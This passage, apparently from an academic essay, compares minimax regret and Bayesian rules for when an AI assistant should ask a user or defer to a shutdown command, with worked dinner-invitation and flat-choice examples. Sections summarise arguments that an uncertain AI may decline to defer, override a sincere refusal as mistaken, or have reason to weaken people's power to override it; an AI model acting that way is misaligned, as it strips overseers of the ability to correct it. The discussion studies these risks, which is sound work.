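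A robot that minimised maximum regret would also act on legacy code without asking, as one that maximised expected utility would. If the robot always asks, its regret is 3 when the code is legacy and the version is 1.0, because the human turns down a useful deletion. If it asks only about modern code, its maximum regret is 1, which occurs when legacy code fails on version 2.0.

The robot could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then approve exactly the two combinations that work, which would raise the expected payoff to 2 and lower the maximum regret to 0. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to share everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The same is true if the human already knows everything the robot knows.

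Partly improving the user's information can make the robot ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks if the user sees only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other immediately, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the robot a slightly larger set of messages can also make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, no penalty for asking and a rational human, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

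### Neth's argument against guaranteed deference

Neth argues that an AI uncertain about human preferences might still not defer, either because it doesn't value learning about them or because it doubts that a human's response reveals them.

Neth's first reason is that an AI may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem about free information. The theorem can fail for agents that use sets of probabilities or give extra weight to bad outcomes. It also requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule, and Neth doubts that an AI would be. Exact updating takes too much computation in many large problems, and any physical system can malfunction. An agent that gives even a small probability to updating incorrectly should turn down free information in some situations.

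His second reason applies even when Good's theorem holds. When the hotel's utility to Alice could be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking it outright was worth 40 to Rob and deferring was worth 40.5. If her response is misleading with probability e, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

so Rob books without asking once e is above about 1.2 per cent. Her answer could be misleading because of a poor connection, a lie or self-deception. (Benavoli and colleagues prove that she has nothing to gain by lying to a robot that maximises her utility, but their proof doesn't cover the other causes.) Neth notes that the same thing can happen at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough.

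If Rob could hear Alice's response and then decide for himself, he would never expect to do worse than by booking immediately. When he defers, her response is final, so he can't book the hotel after she refuses. At an error rate of 2 per cent, listening is worth 40, since he would book whatever she said, while deferring is worth slightly less.

One reply is that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify a person's preferences correctly, and he sees no reason to think a prior over those preferences is easier to specify. Suppose an assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that a user wants something, and she refuses it. If the assistant thinks she errs 1 per cent of the time, it should still be about 91 per cent sure that she wants it. If its prior was bad, it would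 treat a sincere refusal as a mistake.

A wrong model of how people make mistakes can have the same effect. Clark (*The Veto Variable*, 2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it. He exempts agents that are uncertain about their objectives, but only under the off-switch literature's conditions on their calibration and on human rationality. A designer also can't safely tell an AI that people never err. As Neth says, an assistant that believed this would be bad at many useful tasks.

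### Which objections apply to minimax regret

If the menu of options is fixed, a truthful answer can't raise minimax regret, so the worry about not valuing information doesn't apply to a regret minimiser. This result is in one respect stronger than Good's theorem, which shows only that information won't make things worse on average. But an answer may not lower minimax regret either, so a regret minimiser may still see no reason to ask a question if asking has any disadvantage.

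Noisy answers are harder for the rule to handle. Suppose asking the user about dinner carries no penalty, but her answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the assistant commits in advance to doing as she says, its maximum expected regret is 1. If it instead waits for her answer before deciding, it considers every possible prior and updates each by Bayes's rule. After she says yes, the set still contains every probability from 0 to 1 that she wants to go, so accepting and stopping each have a maximum regret of 10, just as they did before she answered. Neth's Rob does at least as well by listening and keeping the final decision, but this assistant does better by committing in advance to follow the answer.

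The possibility of misleading answers therefore affects regret-based deference too, but the threshold is different. Suppose Rob knows only that the hotel's utility is between −10 and 90, and must make a definite choice. If the human's error rate is e, deferring has a maximum expected regret of 90e, while booking without asking has a maximum regret of 10. Rob therefore defers up to an error rate of about 11 per cent if he minimises maximum regret, compared with 1.2 per cent if he maximises expected utility under the uniform prior. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he asks under the first rule but books without asking under the second.

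If it can't randomize, an assistant that follows minimax regret acts without asking only when the possible loss from acting is smaller than the possible gain. It therefore won't delete the folder, however unreliable the user's answers are. A Bayesian assistant that was 99.9 per cent sure she wanted the folder deleted would delete it rather than accept a penalty of 4 for asking, even if her answers were always right. The regret rule has an advantage when such confidence is misplaced, though this depends on the assistant estimating the possible loss and gain correctly.

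The rule also depends on the assumed limit on the human's error rate. If the designer sets this limit too high, the assistant stops asking people whose answers are good enough to use. If the limit is too low, the assistant keeps asking but underestimates its maximum regret. In the dinner question, an assistant that assumed an error rate of 0 when the true rate was 20 per cent would calculate a maximum regret of 4 instead of 6.

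A designer who wants an AI to shut down on command, even when the human may be mistaken, can make its obedience independent of the value of the human's answer. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so no gain from continuing can outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats its locked features in much the same way. The human's mistakes then affect how useful the system is, but they don't give it a reason to disobey.

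## Which preferences are considered possible, and on what scale

The argument for regret-based deference assumed that the user's true preferences are in the feasible set and that every utility function in the set uses the same scale. Someone has to choose the set and the scale before the system asks its first question. Minimax regret also does not weight preferences by probability, so including one unlikely preference in the set can change what the system does.

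### Paying to rule out an unlikely preference

In the dinner invitation example, accepting is worth 10 or −10 and asking lowers the user's payoff by 4. Suppose the assistant has evidence that she wants to accept 99.9 per cent of such invitations. A Bayesian assistant values an answer at 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which is less than 4, so it accepts without asking. The maximum regrets of accepting, stopping and asking are still 10, 10 and 4, so an assistant that minimises maximum regret asks. Over 1,000 invitations, its questions lower her payoff by 4,000 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

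This indifference to probability follows from column duplication, one of the axioms behind the rule. The axiom requires that the ranking of options stay the same when a possibility is added with exactly the same payoffs as an existing one. It is one of the axioms Milnor (1951) used in *Games Against Nature* to compare rules for choosing without probabilities, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate it in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*.

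The column duplication property is useful when nobody has good probabilities. A designer might list "wants to go" once, or split it into nine reasons for wanting to go, all with the same payoffs. Minimax regret recommends asking in both cases. A system that gave every entry equal probability would raise its estimate that she wants to go from 50 to 90 per cent, and would stop asking because of how the designer wrote the list.

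A supporter of minimax regret can also reply that the 99.9 per cent estimate may be wrong, whereas asking loses the user at most 4 per invitation whatever the probabilities are. If she wanted to go to none of the 1,000 dinners, accepting them all would lose her 10,000. But the estimate has to be very wrong before asking is worthwhile. Accepting loses 10(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that she wants to go, and this is more than 4 only if p is below 0.6. She would have to want to skip more than 400 of the dinners, when the assistant expected her to want to skip one.

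A Bayesian assistant can allow for some doubt about its own estimate. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance that the evidence is worthless and that she is as likely to refuse as to accept. The expected loss from accepting rises from 0.01 to 0.06, which is still far below 4. (An early question may be worth somewhat more than this, because the answer is also evidence about later invitations.)

The reply is therefore persuasive for the first invitation if the 99.9 per cent came from other users or from a guess. But it is weak after several hundred approvals from the same person, which minimax regret ignores because she could still dislike the next dinner.

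### The same preferences on a different scale

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it describes, including preferences between gambles. Suppose we divide all the utilities by 10 in the case where the user doesn't want to go, and leave the other case unchanged.

| Option | Utility if she wants to go | Utility if she doesn't | Regret if she wants to go | Regret if she doesn't | Maximum regret |
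|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 6 | −0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The assistant now accepts without asking. (If it could randomise, it would ask about 22 per cent of the time.) In each case she ranks the three options as she did before. Only the relative scale has changed, so that a loss counts for less if she doesn't want to go.

If every option is worth 20 more when she doesn't want to go, the regrets stay the same, because the best option is worth 20 more too. But the change can affect what maximin chooses. Adding 20 to the original utilities in that case makes the worst results 10 for accepting, 0 for stopping and 6 for asking, so an assistant using maximin would switch from stopping to accepting.

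Minimax regret thus needs a common unit but not a common zero. Puppe and Schlag reach a related conclusion about a chooser who is unsure of the facts, such as a firm that may face a boom or a recession. The rule uses only differences within each state of the world, but payoffs must still be comparable across states. If every possible payoff in a recession is below every possible payoff in a boom, minimax regret is no longer the only rule that satisfies the usual axioms, because a rule based on only one of the two states satisfies them too.

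Expected utility has the same problem. If p is 1/2, a Bayesian assistant asks on the original scale, where asking is worth 1 and the other options are worth 0. After the division by 10, accepting is worth 4.5 and asking is worth 2.8, so it accepts. The division has the same effect on its choice as changing the odds that she wants to go from even to ten to one. A prior over preferences therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes this point about an agent that averages over moral theories. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight.

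### Proposals for a common scale

Elicitation systems usually set the scale by convention, with a utility of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, as in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every utility function considered possible. For example, a tenant who barely minds which flat she gets and one who minds a great deal would both have utilities from 0 to 1.

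Philosophers face the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines several ways to put theories on one scale by equalising some statistic of the values each theory assigns to options. The 0-to-1 convention equalises the range. Other proposals equalise the gap between the average option and the best one, or between the average and the worst. These gap-based proposals fail a symmetry test, because they treat a theory on which a few options are terrible differently from its mirror image, on which a few are excellent.

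The article favours equalising the variance. Suppose four options are worth 0, 0, 10 and 10 under one theory and 0, 5, 5 and 10 under another. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 5 and about 3.5, so variance normalisation multiplies the second theory's values by about 1.4.

It matters a good deal whether a method rescales the possible preferences separately for each decision (a narrow method) or once across all the decisions that might arise (a broad method). Suppose an assistant that can't ask must either delete an old folder or leave it alone. Deleting it gains the user 10 under one possible preference and loses her 1,000 under another. If the assistant rescales each preference to run from 0 to 1 for this decision, both mistakes have a regret of 1, so it has no reason to prefer leaving the folder alone. Narrow methods can also recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A.

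A broad method can treat some decisions as more important than others, but it is hard to use because the system would need to know roughly where each option falls among all the options the user could ever face. The article accepts this difficulty because it is about which choice is right and leaves open how to work that out, but an AI needs a method it can use. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by someone who worked on this problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, says of their search for a principled method that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

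The case for these methods is based on a principle of equal say, that equally credible theories should have equal influence. One objection, noted in the article, is that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection is stronger for an assistant with one user, because at most one of the utility functions in the feasible set is hers, and what matters to her is how much she loses.

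An assistant can better set the scale by using something she values equally under every preference in the set, such as a minute of her time. The invitation model already does this, since an interruption lowers her payoff by 4 whether or not she wants to go. Dividing one column by 10 implies that interruptions bother her a tenth as much when she doesn't want to go, and if that is implausible, the new scale is too.

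The choice of scale can decide the result. Total utilitarianism judges a population by its total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by its average wellbeing. If we assume the two agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the stakes in almost any real decision about population are far higher under total utilitarianism, so it determines the answer even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true. If we instead assume they agree about the stakes in worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines the answer. Time or money is probably a safer scale for decisions about dinners and flats, because the stakes under different preferences are easier to compare.

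Even on an agreed scale, one extreme preference can outweigh all the others. The article describes someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining probability to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10 to the power 100 lives. If she maximises expected value, she must refuse to lie even to save billions of people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines this problem mathematically and proposes replacing the ordinary average with either a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, or the median.

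Such views influence decisions more under minimax regret than under expected utility. If the view about lying had a probability of one in 10^200, it would have no practical effect on an expected utility calculation. It would still determine the choice under minimax regret, because lying has the largest possible regret as long as the view is in the set.

### When the true preferences are missing

A designer could avoid this by leaving far-fetched preferences out of the feasible set. But if the user actually has one of those preferences, their regret may exceed the calculated maximum.

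Suppose accepting an invitation would gain the user 20 if she wants to go, and the designer assumes that it would lose her at most 3 if she doesn't. Asking her lowers her payoff by 4. The maximum regrets are 3 for accepting, 20 for stopping and 4 for asking, so the assistant accepts. If the host is someone she has been avoiding and the evening loses her 50, her loss is far above the designer's assumed limit of 3.

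If the assistant had asked, she would have said no and lost only 4, no matter how bad the evening would have been. Underestimating the stakes is therefore most dangerous when it leads the assistant to decide not to ask.

A user's truthful answer may not reveal that the system's set of possible utility functions leaves something out. The system that helps a tenant choose between three flats assumes that only commuting and quiet matter to her. Suppose she has a dog, which flats A and B don't allow, so that A is worth 3 to her, B is worth 2 and C is worth 9. She truthfully says that she prefers A to B. A system with a tolerance of 1.5 stops there and recommends A with a calculated maximum regret of 1, but her actual regret is 6. The set did not contain a utility function in which dogs matter, just as the robot's list of unknown features might not contain the carpet.

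Sometimes a missing preference makes the answers inconsistent with the system's model. If C were the flat that didn't allow dogs, she might prefer A to B and B to C. In the model, the first answer requires her weight on commuting to be at least 0.5 and the second requires it to be at most 0.4. No weight satisfies both, so the feasible set of utility functions is empty. This shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a careless answer or a missing preference.

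The system could restore the set of possible preferences by allowing the answers some error, as *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* does. This treats the dog as noise. It also weakens the system's guarantee, since in that paper's tests the best guaranteed utility fell as the total permitted error rose.

A sincere and careful answer can also lead the system to rule out a person's true preferences if it uses a wrong model of how people choose. Bound questions, for example, assume that the person maximises expected utility when considering a gamble. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* cites classic experiments by Allais and Ellsberg in which people did not do this. It instead uses cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities.

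Suppose a car is worth 0.5 to a customer, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The system offers her a choice between this car and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best car and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. If she treats 60 per cent as though it were 47 per cent, she takes the car. The system concludes that the car is worth at least 0.6 to her and rules out her true utility function. The paper's remedy is to keep a set of possible distortions as well as a set of possible values, and to design questions that narrow both. The paper is about measuring financial risk and doesn't use regret.

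A Bayesian system does no better if its prior gives the true preferences zero probability. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the user says. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the system can then become confident of something false.

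A Bayesian system can include an unlikely preference and give it little weight. If the assistant assigns a 2 per cent probability to a preference under which accepting would lose 50, that preference adds only 1 to the expected loss from accepting, and the assistant may still accept. Under minimax regret, including the same preference raises the maximum regret of accepting to 50, however unlikely the preference is. The designer has to choose between a wide set of preferences, which leads the assistant to ask about nearly everything, and a narrow one, which may leave out the person's actual preference.

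Aryal and colleagues' own agents respond to missing hypotheses by maximising the worst-case expected reward, which is a form of maximin. The paper reports their results as regret, but the agents don't minimise maximum regret. In one test, an agent chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both rules favour the second arm, which has the higher worst case (0.4 against 0.3) and the lower maximum regret (0.3 against 0.5). For the dinner invitation, however, maximin would recommend stopping and minimax regret would recommend asking.

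### Weighting possibilities by the evidence

Halpern and Leung propose a way to keep unlikely possibilities in the set while reducing their influence. The system has a set of priors and gives each prior Pr a weight α between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. It then picks the option with the smallest maximum weighted expected regret:

max over Pr of α(Pr) · ER(x, Pr)

where ER(x, Pr) is the expected regret of option x under Pr. When every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule for a set of priors, called minimax expected regret, which *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) treats as a special case.

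A weight has the same arithmetical effect as a change of scale. Giving "she doesn't want to go" a weight of 0.1 produces maximum regrets of 1, 10 and 4, as dividing her utilities by 10 did. Evidence can determine the weight, however, but not the scale. The utilities still need a common scale before weighting.

After observing some event E, the system updates each prior by Bayes's rule and changes its weight according to how well it predicted E:

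new α(Pr) = α(Pr) · Pr(E) / [max over Pr′ of α(Pr′) · Pr′(E)]

Suppose the user wants to accept each invitation with some fixed probability p. The assistant considers every p from 0 to 1 and initially gives each a weight of 1. After n approvals in a row, the weight on p is pⁿ. If accepting can gain or lose 10, the maximum weighted regret of accepting is the largest value of 10(1 − p)pⁿ. The maximum weighted regret of asking stays at c. The table shows the results for c = 1.

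| Approvals so far | Accepting: minimax regret without weights | Accepting: weighted regret | Accepting: expected regret, uniform prior on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.82 | 1.67 |

With weights, the assistant asks about the first four invitations and accepts the fifth without asking. If she then complains about the fifth, the weighted regret of accepting rises to about 2.7 and the assistant starts asking again. Without weights, it would ask every time.

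The weighted rule can be less cautious than a Bayesian one. A Bayesian assistant with a uniform prior on p would keep asking until it had eight approvals, be indifferent between asking and accepting at eight, and accept after nine. The weighted rule stops asking sooner because by then a low p has little weight and a high p produces little regret.

When asking lowers her payoff by 4 instead of 1, the assistant stops asking after a single approval. If she wants to accept 99.9 per cent of invitations, it will usually ask once and then accept the rest. Over 1,000 invitations she loses about 14 on average, mostly from the one dinner in a thousand that she doesn't want, compared with 4,000 if the assistant asks every time.

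In Halpern and Leung's example, the bakery robot may have broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. If a passer-by truthfully says that the first 100 are intact, the weight on ten broken falls to about 0.39, because the first 100 would all be intact with probability 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. The weighted regret of continuing is then about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. By the same formula, 74 intact cupcakes would have been enough for the robot to continue.

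A Bayesian robot that began with equal probabilities would continue after hearing about just one intact cupcake, because checking was barely worthwhile at the start. At the other extreme, the robot could update each hypothesis separately without changing the weights, which *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) calls prior-by-prior updating. It would then check even after hearing that 990 cupcakes were intact, since the other ten could still be broken.

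Another method, which Halpern and Leung credit to Epstein and Schneider, drops a prior altogether once its likelihood relative to the best one falls to some threshold. Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the invitation example with c at 1, an assistant that minimises maximum expected regret over the remaining priors stops asking after 16 approvals if the threshold is 0.2, and after 29 if it is 0.05.

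Updating the weights in this way is appropriate only if the source of the observations is stable. Four approvals of dinners with friends are poor evidence about a dinner with the user's employer, and an old record may mislead the assistant if the user has since had a child. If the source is stable, the weights of the priors closest to the truth approach 1 and the others approach 0, so the rule comes to agree with expected utility. But evidence can't add a missing possibility to the set. If none of the priors is right, the weight concentrates on those that fit the user's record best, and the assistant acts on them as a Bayesian assistant would.

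## How added or lapsed options change the decision

The argument for regret-based deference was for a fixed set of options. But an assistant may gain access to a new service while it is deciding, or an offer may expire before it acts. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option, so these changes can alter what the assistant does even if they reveal nothing about what the user wants.

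### An extra option that replaces asking with acting

Minimax regret lacks a property that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe it as the requirement that adding an option not change the choice unless the decision maker could choose the new option. Someone who prefers tea to coffee shouldn't switch to coffee after learning that there is also juice. Expected utility and maximin have this property because they score each option independently of the others.

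Suppose the host of the dinner also invites the user to stay for the weekend. Accepting the weekend invitation is worth 18 if the user wants to stay and −30 if she doesn't. The assistant's question covers only the dinner, so if she says yes, the assistant still may not accept the weekend invitation.

| Option | Utility if she wants to go | Utility if she doesn't | Maximum regret, dinner only | Maximum regret, weekend added |
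|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the dinner | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Ask about the dinner | 6 | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| Accept the weekend | 18 | −30 | | 30 |

Before the weekend invitation arrives, the assistant asks. Afterwards it accepts the dinner without asking, although it has learned nothing about her wishes. The weekend has by far the highest maximum regret, so the assistant would never choose it under this rule. But having it as an option raises the best available utility from 10 to 18 if she wants to go, which adds 8 to the regret of every other option in that case. This increases the maximum regret of asking to 12, while the maximum regret of accepting the dinner stays at 10 because it occurs when she doesn't want to go.

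A Bayesian assistant would choose the weekend if it assigned a probability above 5/7 to her wanting to go. But the invitation could never make it switch from asking about the dinner to accepting the dinner, because the expected utilities of those two options stay the same.

When an interruption lowers her payoff by c either way, the assistant keeps asking as long as the new option improves on accepting by less than L − c, which is 6 here. The smaller c is, the larger this improvement must be to stop the assistant from asking. With two possible preferences and a fixed c, adding an option that the question doesn't cover can stop the assistant from asking but can never make it start.

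Randomizing reduces the change but doesn't remove it. An assistant that can randomize always asks when only the dinner is on offer. When the weekend is added, it minimizes its maximum regret, at 8.8, by accepting the dinner 80 per cent of the time and asking the other 20 per cent.

Halpern and Leung show the same effect with their bakery robot. They add a choice that gains 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and loses 20,000 if ten are. This raises the maximum regret of checking from 4,999 to 14,999 but leaves the maximum regret of continuing at 10,000, so the robot now continues without looking in the box.

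### Questions that cover the whole menu

The assistant could instead ask, "What would you like me to say to the host?" If her answer fully reveals her preferences, and every option is still open when she gives it, asking is worth 18 − 4 = 14 if she wants to go and −4 if she doesn't. The regret from asking is 4 in both cases.

With any menu, the assistant can take the best available option after a complete and truthful answer, so asking has a regret of exactly c. Adding an option doesn't change that regret, and it can't lower the regret of the existing options because it can't reduce the best utility available. If asking had the smallest maximum regret before, only the new option could now beat it, which independence of irrelevant alternatives allows.

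The bakery robot would also still choose to check if, after the count, it could take the new option as well as the old ones. In both examples, the problem arises because only some of the options are available after the question is answered.

A question about preferences usually leaves more options open than a request for permission. Flats A, B and C are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6 to the tenant, so the system would recommend C, with a maximum regret of 4. If someone then lists flat D, worth 18w − 1, the best recommendation becomes A, with a maximum regret of 10. A system that tolerates a maximum regret of 5 would have recommended C immediately, but now it first asks the tenant about commuting and quiet. Her answer helps it judge all four flats.

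### Choosing the winner by adding an option

An outsider could exploit this sensitivity. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is better than all the others under at least one possible preference, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable option to the menu.

Let y be the favoured option and k the preference under which it is uniquely best. The added option z is better than y by some large amount B under k, and very bad under every other preference. The proof has three steps:

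1. Under k, y has a regret of B. Every other original option is worse than y under k, so its regret is above B.
2. If B is large enough, y's regret under the other preferences is no higher than B, so its maximum regret is exactly B.
3. If z is bad enough under the other preferences, its own maximum regret is also above B, which leaves y as the minimax choice.

(The particular values that Anderson and Zachary give for z don't work in every case, but the result still holds because both B and the penalty can be as large as necessary.)

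Adding the weekend invitation makes accepting the dinner the minimax regret choice. Adding instead an option worth −5 if the user wants to go and 12 if she doesn't would make stopping the choice. The maximum regrets would then be 12 for stopping, 15 for the new option, 16 for asking about the dinner and 22 for accepting. The result can't be used in favour of asking, because asking is never the best option in hindsight.

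Anderson and Zachary write about public planning, where firms propose projects and a planner chooses among them. National Grid, the British network operator, uses minimax regret as part of its process for deciding which reinforcements to start each year. In one of their examples, a planner can carry out any combination of projects X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. The planner chooses X and Y when Z is unavailable, but Y alone when all three are available. The firm that proposed X therefore loses its contract because of a project the planner never intended to carry out. An assistant that takes offers from shops or other software agents could be manipulated in the same way unless it checked that each offer was real.

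One way to make manipulation harder is to measure each option against the median option under each preference instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary note that their result about adding an option doesn't hold for this version. In the dinner example, the AI would ask both before and after the weekend invitation. But this version no longer measures how far the user could fall short of the best available option, which was the main attraction of the rule. Adding hopeless options can also move the median, though it doesn't affect ordinary regret.

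A more ambitious repair would keep ordinary regret but combine the regrets in a way other than taking the maximum. Anderson and Zachary show that this can't restore independence without bringing back probabilities. They consider any continuous rule that scores an option by its regrets and never improves the score when a regret rises. If there are at least three options, and changing one never affects how the rule ranks the others, then the rule must be equivalent to maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities.

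Improving a third option can add the same amount to the regrets of the other two under one preference. If such additions must never change how those two rank, only the differences between them can matter, and the score has to be a weighted sum of regrets. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a prior over preferences. A designer who wants to use regret without letting other options affect how two options rank therefore has to supply the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

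### Pairwise comparisons that go round in a circle

Menu dependence also means that an assistant can't safely narrow down a long list by comparing two options at a time. Suppose three restaurants have these values under three possible preferences:

| Restaurant | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, X has a maximum regret of 3 and Y has a maximum regret of 2, so the assistant picks Y. By the same calculation, it picks Z over Y and X over Z. If it compared two options at a time and dropped the loser, the final choice would depend on which pair it compared first. When all three are available, each has a maximum regret of 3, so they tie.

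Galeazzi and Marti (2023) point out in *Choice Structures in Games* that a single preference order can't represent choices that depend on which options are available. Theorists instead use a choice function, which gives the agent's choice from each possible menu. In their example, a player who minimises maximum expected regret is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

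### The independence that regret does satisfy

An added option changes the regrets of the existing options only if it is better than all of them under at least one possible preference. Otherwise, the best available utility under each preference stays the same, and so do the regrets. Halpern and Leung call this property independence of never strictly optimal alternatives.

A question that takes some of the user's time is never the best option in hindsight, and neither is a coin toss between existing options. A designer can therefore add any number of possible questions without changing how the assistant ranks accepting and stopping.

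Dominated options, which are worse than some other option whatever the user wants, have no effect either. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) contrasts this with how people behave. In an experiment it describes, 36 per cent of participants chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters also offered an inferior pen, 46 per cent of a second group chose the good one. An assistant that minimises maximum regret would ignore such a decoy. The weekend invitation can change the assistant's decision because it isn't dominated.

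Economists have derived the rule from axioms that include this weaker independence. Anderson and Zachary credit Hayashi with axioms that only regret-based rules can satisfy, and Stoye with a set of eight that only minimax regret satisfies. Another of Stoye's axioms covers options whose value is the same whatever the user wants. If the assistant is choosing between a guaranteed value of 3 and a guaranteed value of 2, adding another option must not make it prefer the 2.

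Accepting these weaker conditions has a benefit that maximin lacks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant's decision won't take effect. In that case the evening will turn out some other way, worth −10 if the user wants to go and 10 if she doesn't. This is equally likely whatever the assistant chooses, so it seems reasonable to ignore it. The expected utilities become:

| Option | Utility if she wants to go | Utility if she doesn't | Maximum regret |
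|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stop | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask | −2 | 3 | 2 |

All the regrets have halved, so an assistant that minimises maximum regret still asks. One that uses maximin switches from stopping to accepting, because accepting now has the highest worst-case utility. In Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms, minimax regret satisfies this kind of independence if the same chance event applies to every option on the menu, but it violates menu independence. Maximin satisfies menu independence but not the other kind. Expected utility satisfies both but requires a prior.

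### In defence of comparing with the menu

A supporter of minimax regret can reply that the rule is meant to compare an option with its real alternatives. If the weekend is available and the user might love it, asking only about the dinner could leave her 12 worse off than she might have been, and a rule that ignored the weekend would not count that loss.

In other decisions, only relative results matter. Anderson and Zachary give the example of planning electricity generation when nobody knows whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. Building the hydrogen network would be expensive, but it would cost the same whatever generating capacity the planner chose. A rule based on total cost could let that expense determine the decision, whereas the expense cancels out when calculating regret.

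The defence justifies assigning a higher regret to asking about the dinner, but it doesn't justify accepting the dinner instead. Accepting beats asking by 4 if she wants to go, and asking beats accepting by 6 if she doesn't. The weekend invitation doesn't change those differences, and neither option lets her have the weekend. It adds 8 to both regrets in one case, so that case counts for more in the maximum even though the assistant has no new evidence that it is more likely. The higher regrets are still a good reason for the assistant to look for a better question, such as one that covers both invitations.

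### When an option lapses

Options can also disappear between making a plan and carrying it out. Suppose the user receives another dinner invitation in the morning, and the assistant can't reach her until lunchtime. Accepting is worth 10 if she wants to go and −5 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 4 if she wants to go, because the delay means a worse seat, and −2 if she doesn't. Until noon, the assistant could also take her off the host's guest list permanently, which is worth −20 if she wants to go and 3 if she doesn't.

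| Option | Utility if she wants to go | Utility if she doesn't | Maximum regret in the morning | Maximum regret at lunchtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −5 | 8 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask | 4 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave the guest list | −20 | 3 | 30 | |

In the morning, the assistant plans to ask her at lunchtime. At noon, the chance to leave the guest list lapses. When the assistant recalculates, accepting has a maximum regret of 5 instead of 8, so it accepts without asking. Anyone who checked its plan that morning would have expected it to ask her.

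Asking one question that covers the whole menu would not prevent this, because that protects against added options, whereas losing an option can lower the regret of acting. Asking also has a regret of 6 if she wants to go but only 2 if she doesn't, before counting the guest list. Because these regrets differ, an extra option can create a reason to ask, which couldn't happen when an interruption lowered her payoff equally in both cases.

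With these numbers, asking is worth exactly as much as accepting with a probability of 40 per cent, so an assistant that could randomise wouldn't need to ask. The reversal would still occur, however, if asking were worth 4.5 instead of 4 when she wants to go. The assistant would then plan in the morning to ask with a probability of about 94 per cent, but at lunchtime it would ask with a probability of only about 59 per cent.

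Economists call this behaviour dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent chooses the best plan by its own standard, then prefers to abandon it partway through. In Halpern and Leung's example, a diner choosing between two restaurants is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains basil. The Chinese restaurant serves stir-fry, which contains MSG, and plain rice, which is safe but dull and has a utility of 0. After choosing a restaurant, the diner can't switch.

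At the start, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice. Its maximum regret is 5, because the diner might have enjoyed the Italian food. Once the diner sits down, the Italian food is no longer available. With only the two Chinese dishes left, rice has a maximum regret of 3 and stir-fry has a maximum regret of 2, so the diner orders stir-fry. The regrets imply that the stir-fry plan had a maximum regret of 7 at the start, the highest of the three plans.

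Halpern and Leung report a 1993 result by Epstein and Le Breton that dynamic inconsistency arises for any non-Bayesian approach that satisfies certain minimal assumptions. Their later paper, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, qualifies this. One of the assumptions is roughly that if someone would rather bet on one event than another, changing the size of the prizes shouldn't reverse that preference. Minimax expected regret can violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't prove that a regret minimiser must be inconsistent. Consistency is possible, but requires either a different menu or restrictions on what the agent believes.

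### Keeping lapsed options in the calculation

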